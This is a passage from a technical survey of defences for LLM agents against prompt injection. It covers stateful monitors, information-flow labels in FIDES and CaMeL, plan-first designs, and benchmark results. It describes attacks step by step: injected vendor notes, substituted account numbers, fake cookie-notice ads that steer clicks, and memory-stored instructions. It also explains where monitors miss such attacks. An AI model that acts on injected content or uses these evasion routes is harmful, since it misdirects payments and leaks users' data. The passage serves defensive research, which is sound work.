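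*Trident* distinguishes two properties of a policy P. A(P) is the set of calls that the policy allows at some point, and L(P) is the set of sequences of calls that it allows. For instance, a policy may allow the agent to read an email and reply to it, but only in that order. Both calls are in A(P), but a sequence that starts with the reply is not in L(P). A tool list and a fixed plan can allow the same calls but very different sequences.

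A harmful sequence can combine different kinds of calls. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note make the agent copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send this file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so a check of that call alone would find nothing wrong. A fixed plan would block the copying if it required a call outside the plan, but not if the plan already included writing a report and the attacker only changed what went into it.

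An agent can produce such combinations even when every call passes its own check. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on an open-weight model 60 times on a task where individually permitted disclosures could together exceed the user's consent. The disclosures exceeded it in 22 runs. A guard that checked only whether each action fitted the user's intent did not measurably reduce this number, while one that took the combination into account reduced it to zero. In a separate offline audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every kind of violation tested. The paper points out that this was because the model behaved well, not because a monitor stopped it.

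### Rules that remember earlier calls

A monitor can prevent many of these combinations by recording what the agent has already done. In *Trident*, a policy is a state machine that tracks how far the task has progressed and can save values from earlier calls to use in later checks. The payment rule in the paper's main example allows one payment of at most $5,000 to a vendor on file. A successful payment uses up the rule, so a second payment needs the user's approval.

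CFI researchers had already built similar monitors for programs. De Clercq and Verbauwhede describe one that uses a state machine to follow a program's requests to the operating system. It can detect within three processor cycles a sequence that the program should never produce.

Designers who limit totals must decide when to count a call. *AGATE* (2026) can limit the size of each payment, the total amount and the number of uses. It deducts from an allowance when it approves a call, before the tool runs. The monitor in *Agenra* (2026), which has a formally verified core, also counts every admitted attempt, even if the outcome is unknown. This is cautious, because a payment may go through even though the confirmation never arrives. But a payment that failed can use up the allowance and block a legitimate retry. The proofs in *Agenra* assume that calls happen one at a time. If two payments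 ran at once, both might pass the check before the monitor deducted either.

Some rules depend on where a file's contents came from. The monitor built by Hossain and colleagues gives each new file the combined history of everything the agent used to make it. In the invoice example, `report.csv` keeps its link to the raw rows, and the monitor can compare that link with the user's instruction to send only totals. If the history is incomplete, the monitor returns "unknown". In the strict setting that Hossain and colleagues tested, it blocks calls with that result as well as clear violations.

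The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 attempted violations. For one of the agents, it reduced the share of unsafe actions carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%, though the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. These results are good for a problem that checks on single calls largely miss, but fall well short of a guarantee. The method also depends on the monitor having access to every operation and on the user's instruction being clear enough to check.

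### Violations that no single run reveals

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor cannot detect some violations even if it remembers everything in the current run. Their example is an assistant that may tell others when the user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. Suppose the user has the same free slots in two different weeks, but one busy period is an ordinary meeting in the first week and a confidential job interview in the second. If the assistant offers Monday in the first week and Thursday in the second because of the interview, its choice depends on information it was not supposed to use. Both days are free in both weeks, so neither offer looks wrong on its own.

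The policy is a form of noninterference that permits some private information to influence the output. For a run t, let low(t) be the ordinary inputs, hi(t) the private context and obs(t) what the agent discloses. The function D picks out the part of the private context that may affect the disclosure, here the free slots, and α picks out the part of the disclosure that matters to the policy. The policy requires, for any two runs t and t′:

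if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

A single run always satisfies this condition, because comparing it with itself gives the same disclosure on both sides. A monitor that looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore misses every violation of this kind, however intelligent it is.

Pandey and colleagues asked nine language models to judge an example of this kind. The models almost always approved the individual actions, but flagged the problem when they saw both runs together. None of the six existing guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs. Even a monitor that compares runs can gather only statistical evidence about a model whose answers vary by chance. The alternative is to accept false alarms. For example, blocking all messages after the agent reads the private reasons would also stop it from arranging the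 meeting.

### How far the analogy goes

In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, a 2026 article from the security company Trend Micro, Park uses "return-to-tool" for attacks in which injected text makes an agent misuse its approved tools, and compares those tools to the gadgets in return-oriented programming. The limits of this comparison affect which defences are likely to work.

Gadgets are by-products of code written for other purposes. No legitimate run jumps into the middle of an instruction, so a CFI policy can forbid this without any loss of functionality. An agent's tools, however, are provided because some task needs them, so restricting them can make the agent less useful. In this respect an agent is more like smbclient, which also exists to carry out a wide range of commands, than like the typical target of return-oriented programming.

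But it is also easier to write rules about tools than about gadgets. An agent may have a few dozen tools, each with a name and defined arguments, while a C library has many thousands of gadgets. A CFI check uses only the destination address of a jump or return, whereas an agent's monitor has access to the details of a call, such as a payment of $4,000 to a particular account. A rule about total spending is therefore straightforward to write for an agent, but has no natural equivalent in CFI.

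It is also harder to say which paths an agent should be allowed to take. For programs, the ideal policy that Carlini and colleagues describe has an exact definition, even though nobody can compute it. An agent's plan comes from a request in ordinary language, which may not specify which runs are legitimate. ControlValve, a defence described in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), applies CFI to agents by having a language model write a graph of permitted calls and ordinary-language rules for each transition. Software checks each call against the graph, and then another model judges whether it follows the rules. If the first model writes the rules too loosely, they stay too loose for the whole task, even if no attacker has influenced the planning.

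A return-oriented programming attack needs a memory error. If developers fix the error or use a language that prevents such errors, the attack fails regardless of what the control-flow graph allows. An attack on an agent needs no comparable fault, because agents are meant to read text from other people. That text can also affect an agent long after the agent reads it. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) reports that, with all three models tested, instructions stored in an agent's memory changed which tools it used, and in what order, during later harmless tasks. Separating the memory by role reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

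## Attacks through data that leave the plan intact

Programs often store security decisions as ordinary data, such as a variable that records whether the current user is an administrator. An attacker who changes that variable through a memory error gains an administrator's powers, although every jump, call and return still follows the control-flow graph. Control-flow integrity (CFI) doesn't detect the attack, because the program is following a path its programmer wrote for real administrators.

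Chen and colleagues showed in 2005 that these non-control-data attacks were a realistic threat to common server programs. According to de Clercq and Verbauwhede, researchers used to assume that such attacks could only leak or corrupt data. Work on data-oriented programming in 2016 showed that an attacker who controls a program's data can make the program's own legitimate steps carry out any computation without leaving the control-flow graph.

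Attackers can also target the arguments of a legitimate call. Ispoglou, AlBassam and colleagues (2018), in *Block Oriented Programming*, give the example of `execve`, which Unix programs use to launch other programs. If a program is going to call `execve` anyway, an attacker who controls the arguments can run any command. They also built a tool that searches for data-only attacks and tested it with 13 attacker goals on 10 popular programs. It found an attack in 81% of cases, even under an ideal CFI policy. The tool assumes that the attacker can already write any value to the program's memory, so the figure shows how much CFI leaves open, not how often attackers gain that ability.

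Data-flow integrity is the corresponding defence. An analysis determines beforehand which parts of a program may write each value that another part reads, and run-time checks stop the program if a value came from anywhere else. If only the login code should set the administrator variable, a value written by an overflow would fail the check. But programs read and write memory constantly, and in 2018 Ispoglou and colleagues knew of no practical defence of this kind because tracking the data added too much overhead.

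For agents, the tracking adds little overhead, because an agent makes far fewer tool calls than a program makes memory accesses. Deciding which data may influence which action is harder, because most useful tasks involve some untrusted content.

### Altered arguments

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice from a company called Acme, and the planner writes this plan:

```
invoice = files.read("acme-invoice.pdf")
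details = quarantined_model("Find the account and amount", invoice)
bank.pay(details.account, details.amount)
```

If an attacker has replaced the account number in the file, the interpreter follows the plan exactly but pays the attacker. *SPA* points out that the file doesn't need to contain an instruction. A filter that looks for hidden commands would find only an account number, and a model that never obeys injected text would still copy the attacker's number.

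Altered arguments can also leak data. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, describe a user who asks an agent to debug an application and email a report to a teammate. Text injected into a log file makes the agent add settings from a private configuration file to the report. The agent sends the requested email to the right person, but the body contains secrets. Memory can cause similar leaks without any attack on the plan. If an agent stores one user's private budget, the figures might later appear in an answer to someone else.

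### Following data with labels

Software can catch these substitutions by attaching a label to each value and checking the labels before a tool call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two most common kinds. Integrity labels mark data as trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality labels mark it as public or secret. More detailed confidentiality labels list who may read the data.

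FIDES, a system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, uses both kinds. It works in three steps:

1. **Attach.** When a tool reads something, FIDES labels the result as a whole or labels each field separately. An email's body might be untrusted, with the sender and recipients as its permitted readers. The user's request is normally trusted and public.
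2. **Combine.** When a new value depends on several others, it gets a label at least as restrictive as each of theirs.
3. **Check.** Before a tool call runs, FIDES compares the labels of the call and its arguments with the policy for that tool.

The symbol ⊔ stands for combining labels. For integrity, one untrusted source is enough to make the result untrusted:

trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted.

For confidentiality, only people who may read every source may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read a report, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read an email, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

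Language models make the second step less precise, because software can't reliably tell which parts of a prompt influenced the answer. FIDES therefore gives the answer the combined label of everything in the prompt. Other researchers have proposed finding the parts that matter and regenerating the answer from those alone, which could justify a less restrictive label.

For the third step, Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if the choice of call and all its arguments are trusted. The second allows a call to send a value x to a set of recipients R only if

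R ⊆ readers(x),

which means that every recipient must already be allowed to read x. On its own, the second policy doesn't stop an injection from causing an email, but it limits who can learn what from it.

In an ordinary agent loop, the first policy would soon block almost everything, because once the model has read one untrusted email, its whole prompt and every call it chooses afterwards are untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding results from the planner in variables, as in the dual-model pattern, but only when a result would make the planner's prompt more restricted. The planner still sees any trusted fields.

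Suppose the user asks for a summary of three emails as a Slack message to a colleague. The integrity labels are then as follows:

| Item | Where it comes from | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| The choice to read three emails | The planner, from the user's request | Trusted |
| The emails | Outside senders | Untrusted |
| The summary | A quarantined model that reads the emails | Untrusted |
| The choice to send a message | The planner, which has not seen the emails | Trusted |
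| The recipient | The user's request | Trusted |

A policy can require the call and the recipient to be trusted but accept an untrusted message. This allows the task and prevents any email from changing who receives the summary. An email could still make the quarantined model write an empty summary. Requiring a trusted message would prevent this but also block the user's request.

The same problem is more serious for payments. The first policy refuses the payment to Acme because the attacker's account number came from an untrusted file. It would also refuse the payment if the file contained Acme's real account number, because the label records where a number came from, not whether it is correct. *SPA* reports that turning on label checks for complete plans reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. Most of the loss came from legitimate plans that passed untrusted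 tool outputs to actions requiring trusted input.

### What the FIDES tests covered

With agents running on GPT-4o, attacks in AgentDojo succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES without policy checks. With the checks on, none succeeded. These counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues judged AgentDojo had scored wrongly.

However, the payment policy in these tests was weaker than the basic one. It required the decision to make a payment to be trusted, but did not check the labels of the arguments. If the planner chose the payment before seeing any untrusted text, the call could go ahead with an account number from an untrusted file. The tests therefore show that FIDES can stop injected text from starting a payment, but not that it can stop an attacker from redirecting a payment the user requested. FIDES could enforce the stricter rule, but it would then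 refuse more legitimate payments.

The labels were also easier to assign than they would be in practice. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company setting up an agent doesn't know which fields future attacks will use, and might trust one that an attacker later finds a way to change.

One AgentDojo attack makes the agent tell the user that a particular place is well worth visiting. Costa and colleagues didn't count this as a successful injection, because it neither changes the agent's calls nor reveals private data. FIDES doesn't prevent the attack, but the recommendation keeps its untrusted label, so an interface could warn the user or hide the text.

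### CaMeL's data policies

CaMeL's labels record where each value came from and who may read it, and its policies are Python functions that can check both. Foerster and colleagues explain that a policy can stop a confidential document from going to an unauthorised address, even if the quarantined model took that address from an attacker's text. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox that permits or forbids email as a whole. If the sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data in a message that looks normal.

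Such functions can do more than check whether data is trusted. In the earlier request about Bob, whose address was in the meeting notes, a policy could allow the email if the address came from the user or if its owner already has permission to read the document. Bob's real address would then pass if he had access to the document, even though it came from untrusted notes, but a stranger's address would be blocked.

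But someone has to write these functions correctly. *SPA* notes that CaMeL's protection depends on each tool's policy being complete. A label comparison, by contrast, applies the same rule to every tool. Qu and colleagues expect hand-written policies to become impractical when users install many tools from outside developers. People also differ in what they are willing to share. Foerster and colleagues think some policies would have to adapt to each user with the help of a trained model, which could get the policies wrong.

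The policies also block useful work. Garby and colleagues report that turning them on halves the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completes.

### When a plan declares untrusted data trusted

A user who asks an agent to pay an invoice usually wants it to use the account number on the invoice. The plan can allow this by declaring the number trusted, as with the `endorse` instruction in Garby and colleagues' LLMbda. But if the number is the attacker's, every later check will treat it as trusted too.

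An explicit instruction at least makes these decisions easy to find, because a reviewer can search a plan for each use of `endorse` and ask whether it is justified. Automatic exceptions are harder to review. Costa and colleagues mention that a document could be marked as trusted after a detector finds no prompt injection in it, but they warn against relying too heavily on such detectors. These detectors also look for instructions, so they would probably miss a false account number.

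The system in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* limits each declaration to one argument. Suppose an agent is repairing a failed software build, and a log that outsiders can influence names the file that caused the failure. Trusted code can check that the name is a valid path within the project and release it for use in the field `file_path`. The log still cannot choose the tool or mark the repair as approved. If W is content that an attacker could have written, X is a protected field and D is an authorised release for that field, the rule is

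W ↛ X unless W → D → X.

The defense is meant to prevent what the paper calls "authority laundering", in which a value that should serve only as evidence gains the power to direct an action. The agent safely completed 231 of 400 runs on coding tasks, and no call got past the checks without the required authority. However, a valid path can still lead to the wrong file, because the release limits where a value can be used but doesn't ensure that the value is correct.

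### Altered conditions

Untrusted data can also determine which planned step runs. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to look up a hotel in Paris and book it if its rating is above 4. A quarantined model reads the ratings and reviews and answers true or false. An attacker who can influence that answer decides whether the booking happens, even though the user specified the hotel and the dates.

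FIDES has an optional exception for answers like this. A true-or-false answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits, which makes it very hard to inject a new instruction through such an answer. A policy can therefore let the planner act on the answer even though it is untrusted. However, an attacker who controls a true-or-false answer can still cause or prevent the booking.

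Foerster and colleagues let a planner based on FIDES read true-or-false answers, but they limited how often it could use the same variable because repeated questions could eventually reveal everything in it.

*SPA* has a stricter rule, under which every step inside a branch depends on the branch's condition. Let pc be the combined label of the conditions that lead to a step, starting from the label of the user's request, and let λ(x) be the label of an input x. A step with inputs x₁, …, xₙ then has the label

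pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ).

If the reviews are untrusted, the booking is untrusted too, even when all its arguments come from the user. If the booking tool requires trusted input, SPA rejects the plan before it starts, which stops the attack but also leaves the user without a hotel.

Any rule about conditions also depends on correct labels. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions, which were untrusted, but the planner could see the amounts and dates, which the test treated as trusted. The planner judged a large transaction suspicious and changed the password, and the policy allowed it. If an outsider could have chosen the amount, the trusted label would have been wrong and the outsider could have influenced the decision.

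### Branch Steering

Conditions matter most for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. In the computer-use plans that Foerster and colleagues examined, about 24 of the 40 branches in an average plan depended on a model's reading of the screen. On AgentDojo, the figure was about two out of four. Foerster and colleagues call an attack Branch Steering if it uses on-screen content to push an agent down a harmful path already in its plan.

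Two demonstrated attacks target an agent that writes its whole plan before it sees the screen. A quarantined model then gives the interpreter a description of what is visible and the place to click. In both attacks, the attacker controlled only an advertisement on a web page. In the first, the advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan already included closing cookie notices, so the interpreter allowed the click, which took the agent to the attacker's website. In the second, an altered image in the advertisement made the model choose the wrong link elsewhere on the page and give a plausible reason for its choice.

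Foerster and colleagues also tried two redundancy checks. One compares the model's answer with the underlying structure of the page, and the other asks a second model to judge the answer against the screenshot. They tested both on imitation cookie notices and on 17 ordinary tasks, with up to five attempts at each task:

| Check | Reported detection rate | Tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Page structure | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 |
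| Second model | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 |

The two detection rates are not directly comparable because each check was tested against a different version of the attack. The paper's explanation also suggests that some of the reported detections may be runs in which the attack failed because the plan handled cookie notices differently. Nearly all the false alarms involved real cookie notices. The altered image got past both checks, even at a setting that favored security despite many false alarms.

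These results are poor, given that Foerster and colleagues tuned the checks to this kind of attack. A broader check might catch more attacks, but it would probably also interrupt more ordinary tasks.

The plan still limits what Branch Steering can achieve. Foerster and colleagues compare several possible goals:

| Attacker's goal | What the plan must already contain | False answers needed from the model |
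|---|---|---|
| Send the agent to a malicious website | A routine step, such as closing a notice | One |
| Keep the task from finishing | A step that looks for something on the screen | One |
| Redirect money | A payment, on a site where the agent is logged in | At least two that fit together |
| Steal data | A step that reads data and a later one that sends it | At least two |
| Cause an action that is not in the plan | Not applicable | Impossible |

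A person who asks an agent to look up a weather forecast is therefore at much less risk than one who asks it to make a bank transfer. But an action can be very broad, since a plan for a web task consists mostly of clicks.

### Why labels do not work for clicks

In `send_email(recipient, body)`, each argument has a fixed meaning. A policy can require the recipient to come from the user and let the body come from anywhere. In `click(x, y)`, the arguments are screen coordinates, whose meaning depends on what is displayed there. The same call could log in to an account, delete a file or open a malicious website.

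A policy also can't tell safe clicks from harmful ones by checking where the coordinates came from. They come from a model that has looked at the screen, and an attacker may control part of the screen. A policy that required trusted coordinates would refuse every such click, while one that accepted untrusted coordinates would allow them all, including clicks on the attacker's advertisement.

To write a useful policy, a developer would need software that translates each click into a meaningful action, such as pressing the payment button on a particular bank's website. The policy could then refer to the bank and the payment instead of a position on the screen. Foerster and colleagues leave this translation to future work. It would have to be reliable even when an attacker controls part of the page, the same problem that defeated the redundancy checks.

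### Altered judgement

Some tasks require the agent to give an opinion. Suppose a journal editor asks an agent to review a submitted paper, and the plan is to read the paper, have a quarantined model assess it and save the review. The paper's author has added a sentence saying that leading experts consider it the best work in the field. If this sentence makes the model more generous, the editor gets a misleading review, even though the sentence contains no instructions and the agent makes only the planned calls.

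Qu and colleagues, who give this example, call the missing property judgement integrity. Let q be the user's request, d the untrusted material the agent has to read, and J(q, d) the agent's decision, such as a score or a ranking. Let δ be an addition that is irrelevant to the task, meaning that it would not change the answer of a correct reasoner, and let d ⊕ δ be the material with that addition. Judgement integrity requires, for every such δ,

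J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d).

For the review, this means the score must be the same with and without the author's boast. The same condition applies when an agent compares products for a shopper and a seller adds flattering but empty text to a product's reviews.

Strict equality is a demanding standard for language models because a model can give the same paper different scores on two attempts. A tester would have to compare average scores or the range of scores instead. The condition also doesn't cover false evidence. If the author invents an experimental result, even a careful reviewer may give a higher score, so the invention doesn't count as irrelevant.

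Labels cannot enforce this condition because they can show that the paper influenced the score, but not whether the model gave each sentence the right weight. Every score depends on the paper, so it is untrusted whether or not the boast affected it. A policy based on these labels would have to either reject all scores or accept the inflated ones too.

Keeping the untrusted text from the model doesn't work either, because a reviewer has to read a paper to assess it. Qu and colleagues point out that the untrusted data is the evidence for the judgement.

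For this reason, they rate CaMeL as giving no protection to judgement but full protection against injected instructions and unauthorised data flows. The full rating is too generous, because Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can miss some dependencies. Filters that remove injected instructions get partial credit for protecting judgement, because some manipulation takes the form of commands. But a boast contains no command for them to remove, and a filter that removed every favourable claim from a paper would also remove part of what the reviewer needs to assess.

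The condition also involves two versions of the material, so a monitor that sees only one run cannot check it. The same problem arose with the assistant that chose a meeting day because of a confidential interview. Here, the monitor would need to identify the irrelevant sentences and repeat the review without them, and doing that well requires much of the judgement the monitor is supposed to protect.

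## What a fixed plan costs in completed tasks

If a user asks an agent to pay a particular bill, the planner can list the steps in advance. The agent will read the file and then send the money, and the plan can leave a blank for the account number. If the user asks the agent to do what Jane's email says, the email might call for a payment, three replies, a calendar entry or nothing at all, so the planner can't reliably list the steps without reading it. The second request is a data-dependent task, meaning that the right next step depends on untrusted content the agent hasn't read yet. A plan fixed in advance protects the agent from that content but also stops it from doing what the content legitimately requires.

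### Three degrees of dependence

*Trident* sorts requests by how much of the plan depends on outside content. A request with no dependence specifies every action, such as emailing Jane to say that the user will be 15 minutes late. A request with partial dependence specifies some details, such as whose email to act on or which account to pay from, and leaves the rest to the content. For example, a user might ask for help with the unfinished tasks in Jane's email about a weekend buffet. A request with full dependence specifies only where to look, as in "Do what Jane's email says".

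Partial dependence varies in degree. Sometimes the user names the action and the content determines only whether a condition is met, such as whether a venue has confirmed a booking, so the planner can write a branch for it. In other cases the content determines which actions to take and how many. In the main example in *Trident*, a caterer has sent an invoice and several requests about a company event, and the user asks the agent to take care of them. A program could in principle contain a branch for everything a caterer might ask, but the planner would have to anticipate every request. Plans for operating a computer already have this problem, and Foerster and colleagues found that writing them accounted for most of the tokens CaMeL used in that setting.

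Full dependence is a harder problem because the user has asked the agent to follow whatever instructions it finds. According to *Trident*, no policy can always distinguish what the user intended from what an attacker added in these tasks. The paper's goal for them is therefore only to prevent attacks, even if the agent cannot finish the work.

### How many AgentDojo tasks depend on data

Most results for plan-first defences come from AgentDojo. After each run, a checker inspects the simulated accounts to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Few of the 97 user tasks require an agent to change its plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only six that need dynamic planning. *Trident* cites a count of 20 data-dependent tasks from Costa and colleagues, who built FIDES.

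The two counts probably differ because they use different criteria. Li, Wen and colleagues count a task only if an agent could not predict the whole sequence of actions from the request, because some necessary action comes to light during the run. *Trident* calls a task data-dependent if untrusted data can legitimately determine the next action. This also covers a choice between actions that the planner could have foreseen, such as changing a password only if the account shows a suspicious payment.

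A defence could fail every such task and still do well on the benchmark, losing about 6 percentage points by the first count and 21 by the second. *Trident* reports the 20 tasks separately, which makes the loss easier to see. Without user approvals, CaMeL and FIDES completed between 13.7% and 21.9% of attacked runs on these tasks. Across all of AgentDojo, CaMeL completed about half of its attacked runs.

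AgentDojo's scoring also has flaws that affect these rates. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found cases where the injected text overwrites something the user's task needs, such as the amounts on a bill, so that no agent could complete the task. In another case, the checker requires exactly one new message in a person's inbox, so an agent that sends the right message and an extra one fails. After such problems were corrected, an undefended GPT-4o agent completed 72.2% of tasks under attack, up from 60.9%. Runs without attacks are therefore a better basis for comparing how much defences reduce task completion.

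### CaMeL's utility and cost on AgentDojo

Bhagwatkar and colleagues list CaMeL with GPT-4o as completing 53.6% of tasks (± 9.9 points) without attacks. Their own undefended GPT-4o agent completed 83.0%. They could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so they used the published figure, and the two numbers come from separate sets of runs.

*Trident* ran CaMeL again alongside other defences, using newer models and the policies that CaMeL's developers wrote for AgentDojo. The comparison includes Progent, in which a language model writes a list of permitted calls from the user's request and revises it as tool results arrive. These are the results without attacks, with the average cost of a run:

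| Defence | Tasks completed, GPT-4.1 | Cost, GPT-4.1 | Tasks completed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Cost, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | $0.012 | 86.6% | $0.053 |
| Progent | 76.3% | $0.028 | 83.5% | $0.100 |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | $0.034 | 46.4% | $0.076 |
| FIDES, without user approvals | 25.8% | $0.025 | 38.1% | $0.100 |

No attack succeeded against CaMeL with either model, but none succeeded against the undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent either. With that model, CaMeL lowered utility by 40 points, and the user gains protection only against attacks that the test did not include.

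Fixing the plan explains only part of why CaMeL completes fewer tasks. With each model, it completed 39 fewer tasks than the undefended agent. At most 20 of those losses were on data-dependent tasks, so at least 19 were on tasks that a planner could have laid out in advance.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports an even lower completion rate. CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks (29.9%) without an attack and 31.0% of attacked runs, and again no attack succeeded.

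CaMeL's results range from 30% to 54%. The choice of model probably doesn't explain the decline, because the models in *Trident* are newer than GPT-4o. Chance may explain some of it, since the margin of error around the published figure extends down to 43.7%. That is below CaMeL's result with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and just above its result with GPT-4.1, but still well above the figure in *SecureClaw*.

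The set-up is a more likely cause. *SecureClaw* connected CaMeL's released code to the benchmark through an adapter, and small details in an adapter matter. Peters-Gill and colleagues achieved reasonable utility with CaMeL only after they added return formats to the tool descriptions. If an adapter left those formats out, many programs would fail for reasons unrelated to security.

The data policies also reduce utility, as they did in the tests by Garby and colleagues and in *SPA*. *Trident* introduces ReplanInject, a benchmark of data-dependent tasks, and tests CaMeL on it with GPT-4.1. In these tests, a call that breaks CaMeL's policy ends the run. Of the 1,215 runs, 574 ended because the policy refused a harmless call, and another 377 ended because the quarantined model failed to extract a value. A developer might recover some of these tasks with better policies and a better quarantined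 model, without allowing the plan to change.

CaMeL also uses more tokens than an undefended agent. With GPT-4o, Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. A few tasks seem to account for much of this, since the mean was 13,463 input tokens and the median only 3,643. In *Trident*, CaMeL with GPT-4.1 cost 2.8 times as much as no defence, which is consistent with these figures, but with Claude Sonnet 4.5 it cost only 1.4 times as much.

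CaMeL can also be slow. On attacked runs of the banking and Slack tasks, it took 8,417 seconds in total. A simpler defence by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, in which a model rewrites each tool result to remove suspected injections, took 3,348 seconds. That defence offers no guarantee, because an attacker might fool the rewriting model.

### Tasks that require a change of plan

Li, Wen and colleagues built AgentDyn to test what AgentDojo mostly leaves out. It has 60 user tasks, 20 each in shopping, GitHub and daily life, and every one requires dynamic planning. Pairing the user tasks with 28 attacker goals gives 560 attack cases. The tasks are also longer and involve more tools:

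| Average per user task | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 3.49 | 7.10 |
| Applications involved | 1.38 | 3.17 |
| Tools available | 19.87 | 33.33 |

Each task also contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party that the agent must follow to succeed. For instance, a bank might respond to a payment of more than $500 by emailing the user a one-time code. The agent then has to open the inbox, find the code and enter it, though the user mentioned none of this. Or GitHub might reject an upload because of a conflict and return an instruction to download the latest version first. A defence that ignores every instruction in a tool result would fail these tasks, even though the same rule reduces task completion only slightly on AgentDojo.

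AgentDyn also places injections where an attacker could more realistically write them. On one AgentDojo web page, the injection is in the site's main text, even though the site's owner is supposed to be harmless. AgentDyn puts the injection in an advertisement, which an outsider could plausibly buy.

Li, Wen and colleagues tested ten defences. Four of them, Tool Filter, CaMeL, Progent and DRIFT, limit what the agent may do. Tool Filter disables all tools outside a set chosen at the start. DRIFT writes a plan and constraints at the start, but has a validator that can allow departures from them. Each cell in this table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack, followed by the attack success rate:

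| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% / 37.8% | 51.7% / 20.6% | 60.0% / 11.9% | 10.0% / 11.9% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% / 4.2% | 1.7% / 0.0% | 1.7% / 0.0% | 5.0% / 2.5% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% / 1.7% | 25.0% / 1.6% | 13.3% / 0.0% | 3.3% / 0.5% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% / 0.8% | 36.7% / 1.1% | 33.3% / 3.1% | 11.7% / 5.9% |

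CaMeL completed no task with any of these models, or with the eight others that Li, Wen and colleagues tried. Its perfect security score means little here, because an agent that did nothing would get the same score. Tool Filter did almost as badly. It usually disabled tools that looked irrelevant to the request but were needed later, such as the inbox in the payment example.

Agents completed more tasks with Progent and DRIFT, the two defences that can adjust during a run, than with the other two. With the three stronger models, though, they still completed far fewer than with no defence. Progent had trouble assigning the right permissions when there were many tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked nearly everything useful. DRIFT did best of the four but still depended heavily on its first plan. Its slight lead over the undefended Llama agent is a single task, which is worth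 1.7 points on a benchmark this small.

With more capable models, the defences caused the agent to lose more tasks, while their measurable benefit in the test almost disappeared. Without a defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of the tasks, and only 0.9% of attacks against it succeeded. It completed 16.7% of the tasks with Progent and 28.3% with DRIFT.

CaMeL's score of zero may exaggerate the limits of a fixed plan. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the shopping tasks, in which the user asks the agent to check the rating of some shoes bought that day and, if it is below 4.0, to buy a different pair for no more than $100. A planner could write most of this as a program with a branch. It could also prepare for a one-time code on large payments if the tool's description mentioned it. CaMeL scored zero with every model, which suggests that missing descriptions or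 strict data policies may also have contributed, as they did on other benchmarks.

Li, Wen and colleagues also told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, because otherwise the agents often stopped to ask. This makes runs easier to compare, but it excludes designs that ask the user to approve a step outside the plan. Because the benchmark contains only tasks that need dynamic planning, it measures how badly a defence handles such tasks, not how common they are. For an assistant that mostly pays known bills and sends known messages, AgentDojo may be the better guide.

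Like the plan-first designs, ProtectAI's detector, which looks for injections in tool results, reduced utility. Agents using it completed at most 1.7% of the tasks because it could not tell helpful instructions from malicious ones. Repeating the user's request after each tool call preserved utility but stopped few attacks. With GPT-4o, it reduced the attack success rate only from 37.8% to 31.2%.

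### Open-ended requests under stronger attacks

The attacks in AgentDyn use a fixed template, which its developers acknowledge is weak against the latest models. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead generates attacks that adapt to the agent and any defence it has. Another language model writes the injected text and revises it over a small number of attempts, with only the success or failure of each attempt as feedback. AutoDojo covers all three AgentDyn settings and three from AgentDojo.

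Ma and colleagues tested ten defences across five models and found that fixed attacks often made the defences look much more protective than they were. Most defences were either insecure or lost considerable utility. PIGuard, a classifier trained to detect injections, blocked every fixed attack on a GPT-4o mini agent but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. Five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero with that model, but only Progent also withstood adaptive attacks.

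*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect for defences other than plan-first designs. The highest attack success rate on a small Qwen model rose from an average of 21.7% to 41.8%, although the researchers ran the adaptive attacks only on a subset of vulnerable cases.

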